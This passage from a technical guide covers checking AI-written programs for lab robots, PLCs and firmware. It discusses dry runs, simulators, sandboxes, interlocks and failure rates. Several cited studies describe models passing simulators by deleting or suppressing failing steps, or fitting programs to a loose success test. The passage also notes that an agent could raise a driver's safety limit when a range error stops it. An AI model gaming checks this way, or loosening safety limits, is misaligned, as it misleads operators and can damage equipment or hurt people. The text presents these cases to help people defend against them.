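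Running without material also tests whether a program checks its sensors. When the gripper closes on nothing, the program should wait for the `Holding` signal and then stop with a fault. If it raises the lift anyway, either the program waits for a fixed time instead of checking the signal, or the sensor is stuck. The operator can give the gripper a dummy part to continue the dry run past this point.

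The ion-trap researchers did a connected dry run at a second laboratory, at the University of Maryland. They ran the agent and filter on the live control hardware, without signals from trapped ions, and swept representative signal channels through a range of settings. The run tested the connection between software and devices but did not test any calibration.

### Comparing the program with the machine's display

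A good air cut doesn't guarantee that the machine is ready for the next run. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining*, from December 2025, describes an attempt to automate this check on a lathe. GPT-4.1 received a G-code program and a screenshot of the lathe's display, which has three indicator lights. One is green when the collet, the sleeve that grips the workpiece, is clamped. The other two are green when the X and Z axes have found their reference positions.

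A program that starts the spindle needs the first light, and a program that moves an axis needs the light for that axis. The researchers tested 16 program-screenshot pairs, first with instructions only, and then with seven worked examples and an extra close-up of the lights.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Instructions only | With examples and close-up |
|---|---|---|
| Collet clamped | 11 | 8 |
| X axis referenced | 10 | 15 |
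| Z axis referenced | 11 | 12 |
| Program and display agree | 11 | 12 |

The collet was clamped in 9 of the 16 screenshots, so always answering "clamped" would have scored 9, one more than GPT-4.1 scored with the examples and close-up. The collet light also matters most, because a spinning lathe can throw a loose workpiece. Newer models probably read screenshots better, but 16 pairs from one lathe would be weak evidence for any model. The comparison is still worth making, and a person can do it in seconds. If the controller provides the three states as data, ordinary software can compare them without reading an image.

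### When repairs remove the errors and the purpose

The simulators that come with pipetting robots can also be used for an automatic repair loop. In an early example, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues asked two models for Opentrons scripts that replace the liquid that cells grow in (*LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, 2023). They ran each script in the vendor's simulator and returned any error message to the model, for up to five attempts. Some requests listed every step, while others gave only the goal.

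| Model and request | No errors on first attempt | No errors within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, every step | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4, every step | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, goal only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-4, goal only | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

A script counted as successful if the simulator reported no error. The script for a longer procedure also ran without errors, but when the researchers read it more closely, they found that it "merely circumvented errors" and didn't carry out the experiment.

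It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose the simulator rejects a line that draws 250 microlitres into a tip that holds 200. Each of these repairs removes the error:

| Repair | Liquid that reaches the well |
|---|---|
| Draw 125 microlitres twice | 250 microlitres |
| Change 250 to 200 | 200 microlitres |
| Catch the error and continue | None |
| Delete the line | None |

Only the first repair still fulfills the request. The loop can't distinguish it from the others because the simulator checks only whether the robot can carry out the commands. To tell them apart, a reviewer can add up the liquid each well receives in the trace and compare the totals with the request.

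Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a program can still pass a dry run and be wrong. Hsu and colleagues tested six models in a much more detailed simulation, with moving robots and collision detection. After three rounds, a protocol by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed every check, although it didn't remove the seal from a plate before a machine measured the contents. A researcher noticed and told the model, which then added the step. The team therefore has a person review the science after the last repair.

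The laboratory should also start the dry run itself rather than rely on the model to do so. In *ABC-Bench*, scripts did better in the real experiments, where people returned error messages to the model until none remained, than in a separate test where use of the simulator was left to the model. The researchers suspect that the model didn't always check its work thoroughly.

### Approving a trace

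An approval should apply to one exact file. A simple way to ensure this is to store the approved file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and have the machine's computer check that the file's hash still matches before each run. Changing a single character changes the hash. *AutoLab* (2026) describes a different approach, used in a remotely accessible laboratory for wireless networks and robots. Users can check a script in a spreadsheet before they submit it, but the laboratory checks it again on arrival, so any edits made in between are checked too.

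The ion-trap filter keeps a record of scripts it has approved and lets identical copies through without simulating them again. If the operator tightens a limit, the old approvals stay valid until someone deletes them.

Before approving a trace, the reviewer should confirm the following:

- The dry run used the file, library versions and settings that the real run will use.
- The starting state in the dry run matches the machine, including the positions of plates, clamps and zero points.
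- Every device and command in the trace is on the list of permitted ones.
- Every value is within its limits, and so are running totals and combinations of devices.
- Every step of the request appears in the trace, in the right order and with the right amounts.
- The request explains every operation in the trace.
- Each branch that depends on a sensor has a trace of its own, including the branch for a failed sensor.
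- The trace ends with every device in a safe state, and so does each trace that stops on an error.
- A person who knows the equipment has read the trace since the last repair.
- Nobody has edited the program since the dry run. Any edit voids the approval, even a small fix or a changed comment, and the new version has to go through all the checks again.

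## Testing in simulation

A dry run can't show a heater overshooting, because nothing in it heats up. Take a program that has to keep a test chamber near 50 °C, must never let it exceed 56 °C, and switches the heater off at 52 °C. With prepared readings of 50, 51 and 52, the trace shows the heater going off exactly when it should. In a real chamber, however, heat takes time to reach the sensor. If the delay is 20 seconds and the chamber warms by 0.25 °C per second, a few lines are enough to model it:

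```
on_its_way = [0] * 20      # heat not yet at the sensor

def one_second(temp, heater_on):
    on_its_way.append(0.25 if heater_on else 0)
    return temp + on_its_way.pop(0)
```

Each reading now depends on what the program did to the heater. If the program switches the heater off at 52 °C, 20 seconds of heat have yet to arrive, so the chamber climbs to 57 °C and exceeds the limit. Switching off at 50 °C keeps the peak at 55 °C.

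*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) uses the same temperature limits in one of five firmware tasks. In that task, a program can apply the stated thresholds correctly and still fail if it ignores the lag.

### What to model and what it costs

A simulation can reveal a fault only if it models the fault's cause. Each layer of the equipment needs its own model, and some take much more work to build than others.

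| Layer | Faults it can reveal | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Crashes, wrong timing in the compiled program | An emulator, available for many common chips |
| Sensors and displays | Wrong registers, wrong scaling | One model per component, based on its datasheet |
| Circuit | Inverted signals, unconnected inputs | A wiring list and a circuit solver |
| Process, such as a tank or an oven | Overshoot, steps that wait for each other | A few formulas, with measured rates and delays |
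| Motion | Collisions, closed lids, positions out of reach | 3D models and a measured layout |
| Contact | Objects that slip, tip over or jam | Shape, mass and friction of every object |
| Liquids | Empty or overflowing wells | Simple bookkeeping for volumes; drips and films are much harder |

An emulator executes a chip's instructions on an ordinary computer, so it can run the same compiled file that would go onto the board. Robot manufacturers offer similar software for their controllers. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a system that corrects generated programs using event logs and signals from ABB RobotStudio, whose virtual controller reproduces how the real controller behaves and how the arm can move.

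AI agents can now write models of individual components cheaply. Zhao and colleagues used agents to write component models for EmbedGym, a firmware simulator. On the first board, building and checking a model and its tests took the agents an average of 66 minutes and cost an average of $7.94 per task. A person spent less than five minutes per task. One agent wrote the model and another wrote its tests without seeing the model's code, to avoid both making the same misreading. The tests also ran existing driver libraries that already worked with the real component.

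### Firmware that compiles and then fails

EmbedGym, from November 2026, combines emulators for four microcontrollers with models of 41 components, a circuit solver and simulated wireless connections. A language model can use it to set a sensor's value, press a button or inspect a component at a chosen moment.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on 598 tasks. A hidden test might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and then check that the display shows 31 and the alarm light is on. A program passed only if every check succeeded. Each model attempted every task once at each of three levels of feedback, for a total of 14,352 runs.

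| What the model could use | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% |
| Compiler messages and the program's log | 80.8% |
| The same, plus changing inputs and inspecting components | 89.1% |

When the models received only compiler messages, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed on the simulated hardware. The failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst. Also giving them the log improved the results by only 0.9 points, because the models broke nearly as many working programs as they repaired.

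A log isn't enough, as the ultraviolet sensor from the section on commands shows. A wrong control bit had kept the sensor in ambient-light mode, but the model mistook the zero in the log for a normal indoor reading.

When the model could change the inputs, it set the ultraviolet level to 1500 and the ambient level to 49380. Two seconds later, the log showed the new ambient value but still zero for ultraviolet. The model corrected the bit and repeated the test before submitting the program.

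Letting the model change the inputs helped most with analogue sensors. Among programs for these sensors that had failed when the model saw only compiler messages, 29% passed when it could also read the log, and 83% passed when it could change the inputs as well. For programs that exchange messages over a network, the pass rate rose only from 21% to 27%, because the log already includes the other side's replies. Access to the simulator also let a cheaper model nearly match a more expensive one. GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of the tasks with the simulator, at $0.0026 per task, while Grok 4.6 passed 89.5% without it, at $0.075 per task.

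Models missed faults even with full access. In 43.1% of the 501 remaining failures that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model overlooked an error visible in its own simulator output. In another 34.9%, it had tried only normal inputs. It therefore makes sense for a person to choose the difficult cases and read the results, even if the model runs the tests.

To check the simulator, the researchers picked one passing and one failing program for each of 30 tasks and ran all 60 on real boards. The simulated and real results matched for 59 programs (98.3%). The other program read only two of a compass chip's three axes. According to the datasheet, the chip then stops updating, so the program failed in simulation. It worked on the real board because that board had a compatible copy of the chip that keeps updating.

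The 30 passing programs matter most for a decision about real equipment, and all of them worked. But with a sample of 30, the true share of false passes could be as high as about 10%.

### A plate pushed at a closed lid

Lab scripts that move plates between instruments need a simulation of motion. For PRISM, published in January 2026, Hsu and colleagues built one using a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular installation. They added joints and collision shapes to 3D models of their robots and positioned the models using measurements of the real laboratory. The laboratory's control software ran as usual, but the modules that normally connect it to the robots sent its commands to the twin instead.

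The main test was a script for PCR, a method for copying DNA. The equipment has to seal a plate, run it through a thermocycler, remove the seal and measure the plate in a reader. The thermocycler and the reader each need a command to open before the arm can insert the plate. Five of the six models left out these commands, so in simulation the arm pushed the plate against the thermocycler's closed lid. The twin reported which objects had collided, the control software stopped the run, and the model received the message.

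| Simulation runs until no error remained | Models |
|---|---|
| One | GPT-5 |
| Two | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Three | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (with the seal still on the plate) |

After one error message from the simulation, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the mistake in the code for both instruments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the place named in the message, and needed another run to find the same mistake at the other instrument. The test used a single script and models from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but a reviewer should still search the whole script for any mistake the simulation reports.

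Asking a model to check its own script was a poor substitute for the twin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a harder script, which handled two plates, without simulation. It noticed that both plates would end up in the reader, changed the script to put one elsewhere, and eventually declared the script ready. The script still pushed plates into closed instruments and turned a plate the wrong way during a transfer.

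A PCR script from PRISM later ran on the real robots, and the results were consistent with those of a scientist who did the same experiment by hand. But the twin doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, so it couldn't detect the error in the script that left the seal on. It also moves the robots only between preset positions, and can't show when one of them is a few millimetres off on the real machine.

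### Liquid that the simulation doesn't track

Tracking the volume of a liquid is easier than modelling how it behaves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, laboratory software from Google. Before each block of commands runs on the equipment, VERID runs it on a copy of the laboratory's recorded state, tracking volumes, tips and elapsed time. In one test, it rejected a command to lower eight tips into a trough together because the tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long.

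The same simulation did not reveal two faults caused by how the liquid behaved. One occurred in a serial dilution meant to halve a dye's concentration at each step. The pipette tips were positioned at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so each step carried forward almost 70% of the dye instead of 50%. At 70%, eleven steps would dilute the dye about 50-fold instead of 2,048-fold. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing over the height of the well brought the result close to the intended one.

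The other fault came from dye inside the pipette tips. Mixing coated the walls of seven tips with a film of dye that later washed into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre dose. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its correct result looked like the faulty one. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip left dry.

### From simulation to a real robot

Two studies from autumn 2026 ran the same model-written programs in simulation and on real robots. *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs that make a humanoid robot walk to a button and press it, or lift a box. It then took the three programs that did best in simulation for each task and ran each one 15 times on the real robot. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eight tabletop tasks in simulation from one recorded demonstration each. Claude Opus 5.5 improved its programs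 in simulation, and the finished programs then ran on four real robots, with ten trials per task.

| Study | Program or robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Button, program A | 90% | 93% |
| | Button, program B | 90% | 20% |
| | Button, program C | 79% | 73% |
| | Box, program A | 78% | 67% |
| | Box, program B | 70% | 20% |
| | Box, program C | 64% | 7% |
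| Sun and colleagues | xTrainer, two arms | 97% | 91% |
| | Franka, two arms | 96% | 95% |
| | LIFT2, two arms | 80% | 76% |
| | G1, humanoid (four tasks) | 84% | 33% |

The first two button programs had the same score in simulation, so an operator couldn't have used the score to tell which one would work. Program B walked the robot to the right place, but the robot's hand stopped a few centimetres short of the button. This didn't happen in simulation, and more testing there wouldn't have revealed it. Using recordings from the real robot, the model changed the program to make the hand reach further and press for longer. After four rounds of changes, the program succeeded in 9 of 10 trials.

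The robots with fixed bases came much closer to their simulated results than the humanoid did. Sun and colleagues recreated each real trial on the xTrainer and the LIFT2 in simulation, with the objects in the same starting positions, and ran the same program. The outcome matched in 95% of the trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. The humanoid did badly because the simulation held its lower body still. On the real robot, the base shifts whenever the arms move, and the programs didn't compensate.

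These figures support using simulation for an arm bolted to a table, once someone has checked the simulator's model of its surroundings. They give little reason to trust a simulated success rate for a robot that has to balance, or for a task in which an object can slip from the robot's grip.

### How a simulation hides a fault

A wrong dimension in a simulation can make a bad program look good. When Sun and colleagues deliberately set the simulated table 2 cm too low, a program for stacking cups happened to release them at the right height and succeeded in 98% of its practice runs, so the language model made no repairs. With the table at its correct height, the resulting programs succeeded in only 18% to 20% of runs, compared with 96% for a program whose practice runs had used the correct height.

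Repeated repair can also fit a program to the simulator's success test instead of the task. In another of their tasks, a robot had to place a carton upright on a box. A loose test checked only that the carton was on the box, so a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%. The same program scored 0% when the test also required the carton to be upright. The finished system therefore prevents the program from seeing or changing the success test. It also accepts a repair only if the new version does better on starting positions that the model didn't use to find the fault. Without this second rule, a program for opening a drawer still scored 0% after eight rounds of repair, while the full method reached 98% after five.

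Simulated timing is often too regular. In *EmbedAgent*, a firmware benchmark by Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), the simulator runs in a web browser, and every state that a test checks must last at least two seconds because of possible network delays. The tests would miss a valve that opens for 50 milliseconds at the wrong moment. EmbedGym can check individual milliseconds, but it starts its clock when the program's own code begins. On one of its boards, that is 0.4 to 0.5 seconds after power-on, and the tests don't cover what the outputs do before then. García-Carrasco and colleagues expect start-up effects, unsteady sensor signals, communication delays and watchdog resets to show up fully only on real hardware.

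Most simulations also begin from a clean state. EmbedGym resets every component before each run, which makes results comparable, but a real machine starts in whatever state the last program left it. The thermocycler's lid may be closed, the gripper may hold a part, or the heater may still be warm. VERID partly avoids this problem by starting from the recorded state of the real laboratory, but if a person has moved a plate by hand without updating the record, the simulation still starts from the wrong state.

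### Choosing the faults and varying the conditions

Before the first run, someone who knows the equipment should list the faults to simulate, because models that choose their own tests tend to pick the obvious cases. García-Carrasco and colleagues give the example of a pump that has to start when a tank's level is below 30, stop when it is above 80, and keep its current state in between. The pump also has to stop if no valid reading arrives for more than a second. An agent may test a low and a high level, see both work, and miss a fault in the middle range or in the response to missing readings.

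The table gives a starting list for most equipment.

| Fault or condition | How to simulate it | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Freeze the reading during a step | Time out and go to a fault step |
| Plausible idle value | Apply a value that an idle sensor never shows | Report the new value |
| Missing readings | Stop sending them for longer than permitted | Switch the heater or pump off |
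| Slow movement | Use the slowest time that the manufacturer permits | Wait for the sensor |
| Jammed movement | Never report that it has finished | Stop without starting the next step |
| Leftover state | Start with a closed lid or a part in the gripper | Detect it and refuse to start |
| Restart | Stop the program halfway and start it again | Keep the outputs safe and wait for an operator |

After these single faults, the program should run many times with random response times and starting positions from the permitted ranges. If it fails under a share p of the conditions, the chance that n random runs all pass is:

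P(all pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails under 5% of the conditions has a 36% chance of passing 20 random runs and about a 5% chance of passing 60. Random runs can easily miss the extremes, so the slowest and fastest permitted times each need their own run. After a repair, the program should run under new random conditions as well as the ones that exposed the fault.

A simulation can vary unmeasured physical properties in the same way. In one task from Sun and colleagues, a robot passed a mug from one hand to the other. When the simulated mug was three times heavier than in the practice runs, the program succeeded in 10% of runs. After practice with four random combinations of mass and friction, it succeeded in every run. The same method didn't help with a drawer three times heavier, which the robot never managed to open. Varying properties within a range doesn't help when the equipment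 needs a different way of working.

### Comparing the simulation with one measured run

The simulation itself needs testing, and one recording of the real machine is enough to expose large errors. The recording should come from a person operating the machine by hand or from an older program that already runs safely. The engineer then feeds the same commands into the simulation at the same times and compares its readings with the recorded ones.

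In the chamber example, suppose a recording shows that the temperature rises by another 7 °C after the heater goes off, but the simulation predicted 5 °C. At 0.25 °C per second, the real delay is 28 seconds instead of the simulated 20. The program that switched the heater off at 50 °C and passed in simulation with a peak of 55 °C would let the real chamber reach 57 °C. After correcting the delay, the engineer needs a second recording to check the new value, because the corrected model will match the recording used to correct it.

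Sun and colleagues automated this comparison for robot arms. They replayed the recorded movements in the simulation and checked whether the gripper picked up the same objects and whether the objects' outlines matched the camera image. The check passed all six correct simulations. It caught 13 of 16 wrong dimensions that were serious enough to break a working program, including every serious case of a lowered table. It missed every error in mass, because a single successful grasp looks much the same with a light object as with a heavy one.

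The simulated plants that Kim and colleagues built for PLCWorld have not been checked against real machines, so passing a test on them is evidence about the program's logic, but not about how a particular machine will respond.

A written list of everything the simulation leaves out should stay with the program. Each entry should name a possible effect of the omission and another way to check for it.

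| Left out | Possible effect | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid film inside pipette tips | Too much reagent in a well | Measure a dilution of dye |
| Movement of the robot's base | The hand misses its target | Measure the hand's position at low speed |
| Start-up of the controller | An output switches on briefly | Record the outputs with the actuators disconnected |
| Weight and friction of the part | The part slips | Lift a dummy of the same weight and surface |

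### Keeping test code away from real equipment

A program under test may contain the mistakes the simulation is meant to find, so it must not be able to reach a live device. In PRISM, only the interface modules determine whether a command goes to the digital twin or to the real robots. This makes the simulation faithful to the real software, but in a set-up like this, a wrong setting could start a real arm during a test.

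By default, ROS2 programs on the same local network find each other if they use the same domain number, which is 0 unless somebody changes it. A test program that sends speed commands to a simulated robot on `/cmd_vel` can therefore also drive a real robot that listens on the same channel.

The safest place for a test is a computer with no connection to the equipment. If that isn't practical, a sandbox can cut off the program's access. A container, which gives a program its own restricted set of files and connections, is a common choice:

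```
docker run --rm --network none lab-sim python protocol.py
```

The `--network none` option cuts the program off from outside networks, and a container can't use the computer's USB or serial ports unless somebody grants access. The simulator can run inside the same container. The container shouldn't hold passwords for the real machines or the modules that connect to them.

EmbedGym uses two containers. The language model writes and compiles the firmware in one and sends the finished file to the other, which runs the simulation and returns only the logs and the requested component states. This separation prevents the model from accessing the hidden tests and writing a program that merely produces the expected answers.

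VERID has one command that tests a program in simulation and another that repeats the simulation and then sends the program to the real equipment. While a program is still being tested, the model should have access only to the testing command.

Before the first test, the operator should confirm that code in the sandbox cannot reach the real equipment. The test is to try, from inside the sandbox, to read a harmless value, such as a room temperature, from each real device. Every attempt should fail. The operator should repeat this check after any change to the network, the container or the laboratory's software.

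## Interlocks and limits that the program cannot change

An oven can overheat after its program has passed every test, because a sensor works loose or a relay sticks. A language model may add lines like these to prevent it:

```
Interlock := DoorClosed AND (Temp < 80.0);
Heater := HeatRequest AND Interlock;
```

The check is worth having, but it isn't an interlock, even if the variable's name suggests it is. An interlock has to work regardless of what the control program commands, and this check is part of that program. If a later line assigns a new value to `Heater`, the check has no effect. If the controller hangs with the heater on, the check never runs. And if the model deletes the check while repairing something else, the program will still compile and heat the oven.

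### Four layers of protection on one oven

Three more layers outside the program can protect the oven. The driver can refuse any target above 80 °C. A safety controller, a separate industrial computer with its own sensor and relay, can cut the heater's power at 90 °C. A thermal cut-out, a switch that opens when it gets hot, can break the heater's circuit at 100 °C without any software.

| Fault | Check in the program | Limit in the driver | Safety controller | Thermal cut-out |
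|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program asks for 600 °C instead of 60 °C | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Same mistake, after an edit has deleted the check | – | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Control computer hangs with the heater on | – | – | Stops it | Stops it |
| Control sensor comes loose and reads 20 °C | – | – | Stops it | Stops it |
| Heater's relay sticks closed | – | – | Stops it | Stops it |
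| Relay sticks, and the safety controller's limit is 900 °C by mistake | – | – | – | Stops it |
| Program holds 70 °C, but the sample tolerates only 40 °C | – | – | – | – |

The safety controller helps in the middle rows only because it shares nothing with the control program. If it used the same sensor, it would also read 20 °C, and if it used the same relay, it couldn't cut the power when that relay stuck. Each outer layer should have a higher limit than the layer inside it, so that it acts only after the inner layer has failed.

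Each hardware safeguard limits one physical quantity. An ordinary fuse limits current, so it won't stop a heater that draws its normal current for too long. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, but its designer sized it for a particular worst case. If a new program adds a reagent all at once instead of slowly, the reaction may produce gas faster than the valve can release it.

A watchdog cuts the power or resets the controller if the program stops sending it regular pulses. Generated code can defeat it without any bad intention:

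```
def keep_alive():
    while True:
        watchdog.pulse()
        time.sleep(0.5)

threading.Thread(target=keep_alive).start()
```

If a separate function sends the watchdog's pulses alongside the control loop, they continue even when the loop waits forever for a sensor. The program should send one pulse per pass through the control loop, after it has received a fresh reading. For a heater, a watchdog that cuts the power is safer than one that only resets the controller, because after a reset the heater's state depends on the start-up code. Neither type detects a program that runs on time but commands the wrong temperature.

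### Therac-25, where software replaced the hardware

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government records. Hospitals had eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses that caused deaths and serious injuries.

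The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks. For its successor, the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and did not duplicate all the hardware. The software let several tasks use the same memory without proper coordination, and the resulting race conditions played an important part in the accidents.

The Therac-20 shared a software error with the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected its software and interlocks together. The same applies to a generated program that has run for months without an accident. Before anyone copies it to a machine with fewer interlocks, they should find out how often the first machine's interlocks had to act.

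AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 but explicitly left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. After the second accident, AECL blamed a small position switch, changed it and told users that the machine was safer, but four more overdoses followed.

Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it appeared did not make the machine safe, because in complex software "there will always be another bug". The eventual changes included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner say this circuit protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, including errors nobody has found yet.

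A person wrote the Therac-25's software, so the case is not evidence of how often language models make such errors. But it shows why a low expected error rate is a poor reason to leave out an interlock. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. The operator should therefore ask whether each interlock contains software and who can change that software.

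### Reviewed drivers and gates in laboratories

Recent laboratory systems put most of their protection between the model and the hardware. One example is the trapped-ion filter, which applies limits for each device. Three other designs from 2026 take different approaches.

In *PUDA* (July 2026), Ren, Tan and colleagues let an agent choose from commands that engineers have written and reviewed. Each command does one thing, such as dispensing a given volume. Before a command reaches the hardware, the system checks that it exists, that all its inputs are present and of the right type, and that their values are within the allowed ranges. The agent can't rewrite the device code during a run.

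It matters where such a driver runs. Python doesn't protect a limit from other code in the same program:

```
heater._max_c = 600      # overrides the driver's limit
heater.set_target(600)
```

In PUDA, the driver runs in a separate service that receives only named commands and their values, so the agent's protocol can't contain a line like the first one. But the agent may help change the driver between runs, subject to review, and a small installation can run the agent and the driver on the same computer. An agent with access to the driver's files could then respond to a range error by raising the limit. The laboratory can prevent this by keeping the driver on another computer, where the agent's account can't edit files.

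Several laboratories use PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurements. Ren and colleagues report no tests of its safety checks and don't claim that every command it accepts is safe.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, also from July, describe a robot arm that prepares solutions. A language model chooses each action and its values, and a gate then checks three things:

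- The command has the right form.
- The action fits the current stage of the procedure. For example, the arm can't pick up the pH meter while it holds a test tube.
- The action is physically possible in the current state.

If any check fails, the arm doesn't move, and the model receives the reason and plans again. Wang and colleagues tested this on real equipment, where the model had to bring a solution to about pH 5. The table shows how many actions the gate blocked, with and without a memory of lessons from earlier runs.

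| Model | Blocked without memory | Blocked with memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reached the target in all six cases. Each number appears to come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The counts show that the models proposed invalid actions, but not how many would have caused harm. The main text also doesn't report how many unsafe actions the gate let through, which is what an operator most needs to know. The gate relies on a description of the laboratory that the system builds from camera images, so it can approve the wrong action if the system mistakes one beaker for another.

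*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) describes a design for a whole laboratory. Before an action, the system locks the devices involved, simulates the action and checks whether the simulation stays within the limits. During the action, a controller close to the hardware corrects commands that would take the equipment out of the safe range. Rupture discs and relief valves are the last layer of protection and work even if all the software fails.

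The correcting controller uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the equipment is from a limit. The nearer the limit, the more slowly the equipment may approach it. For the test chamber that must never exceed 56 °C, one such rule would be:

heating rate ≤ 0.05 × (56 − T)

When the measured temperature is 53 °C, the chamber may warm by at most 0.15 °C per second. If the program requests 0.25 °C per second, the controller reduces the rate to 0.15, the nearest permitted value. At 56 °C, the permitted rate is zero.

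In theory, the temperature can therefore never pass 56 °C, but the proof assumes that the formula describes the real chamber. If heat takes 20 seconds to reach the sensor, the rule fails. It permits heating at the full 0.25 °C per second until the sensor reads 51 °C, when another 5 °C is already on its way. That heat alone will bring the chamber to 56 °C, yet the rule still permits more. A correct rule would have to account for heat that hasn't reached the sensor yet.

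*Safe-SDL* illustrates the design with one case from chemical synthesis. An AI planner proposed adding a catalyst in a single dose. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the system rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed. The paper leaves systematic results from real deployments to later versions, so it gives no figure for how often the checks catch or miss a dangerous command.

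### What an interlock can't detect

An interlock needs a measurable sign of danger. Many mistakes in generated code produce no such sign, or produce one that no installed sensor detects.

| Mistake or danger | Measurable sign | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Person enters the robot's cell | Open door or broken light beam | Interlock that cuts motor power |
| Arm moves too fast | Speed from an independent sensor | Interlock that cuts motor power |
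| Oven overheats | Temperature | Thermal cut-out |
| Wrong reagent in the right position | Barcode, if the bottle has one | Scan before dispensing |
| Wrong part in the gripper | Perhaps its weight or shape | Scale or camera |
| Hold of 30 minutes instead of 3 | None | Comparing the trace with the request |
| Results saved under the wrong sample name | None | A control sample with a known result |

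*Safe-SDL* retells a case in which an automated synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same molecular mass as the intended substance, so the instrument that checked the product couldn't distinguish them. The system went on to the next reactions and ended with a complex mixture. No interlock would have acted, because no temperature, pressure or speed was wrong. The laboratory then added a second kind of measurement that can tell such molecules apart.

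An interlock trip can also spoil the work it interrupts. When an interlock cuts the power to a heater, people are safe, but the sample has had only part of its heating time. Someone then has to decide what to do with the sample as well as the machine.

### Restarting after a trip

The control program often keeps running when an interlock cuts the power to the motors. This loop moves an arm around a clamp in small steps:

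```
for point in path:
    arm.set_target(point)
    time.sleep(2)
```

If someone opens the cell door for ten seconds when the arm is at the third point, the interlock stops the arm, but the program's loop continues to the eighth point. When the door closes and the power returns, the arm may move straight from the third point to the eighth and hit the clamp.

Closing the door should therefore never start a movement. The safety circuit should require a separate reset, from a button outside the cell where the operator can see that nobody is inside. The program also needs to read the state of the safety circuit and stop its own sequence:

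```
    IF NOT SafetyOK THEN step := 90; END_IF;
90: IF SafetyOK AND ResetPressed AND ArmHome
    THEN step := 0; END_IF;
```

Step 90 is the fault step, in which all movement commands stay off. `ResetPressed` should be true only in the scan in which the operator presses the button. If it stays true while the button is down, a jammed button will restart the machine as soon as the door closes.

An agent may treat an interlock trip like any other error and try to clear it. PUDA lets an agent reset a device if the reviewed list contains a reset command. Resetting is useful for a pump that has lost its connection, but the list shouldn't include a command that resets a safety circuit.

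### How often a protective function fails

Interlocks fail too, and their reliability depends partly on how often the program makes them act. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), the standard uses one measure for functions that have to act at most once a year (low demand) and another for those that act more often or continuously.

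| SIL | Low demand: share of demands on which the function fails | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Take an overfill switch that cuts the power to a pump and fails on 0.5% of demands, which is in the range for SIL 2. If the tank would otherwise overflow once a year, the expected rate is:

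1 demand per year × 0.005 = 0.005 overflows per year

That is one overflow in 200 years. Now a model writes a program that fills the tank once a week:

```
pump.on()
wait_until(pump.stopped)   # overfill switch cuts the power
```

The program passes every test because the tank always fills to the same level. But it uses the emergency switch as its normal way to stop, so there are now 52 demands a year instead of one. The low-demand figure no longer applies, and the new rate depends on how the switch fails:

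- If the switch sticks at random on 0.5% of occasions, the rate is 52 × 0.005 = 0.26 overflows per year, or about one every four years.
- If the switch breaks and stays broken until a yearly test, a fault remains hidden for half a year on average. A failure on 0.5% of demands then corresponds to one such fault in 100 years. With weekly demands, almost every fault causes an overflow before the next test, so there is about one overflow in 100 years. This is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is only SIL 1.

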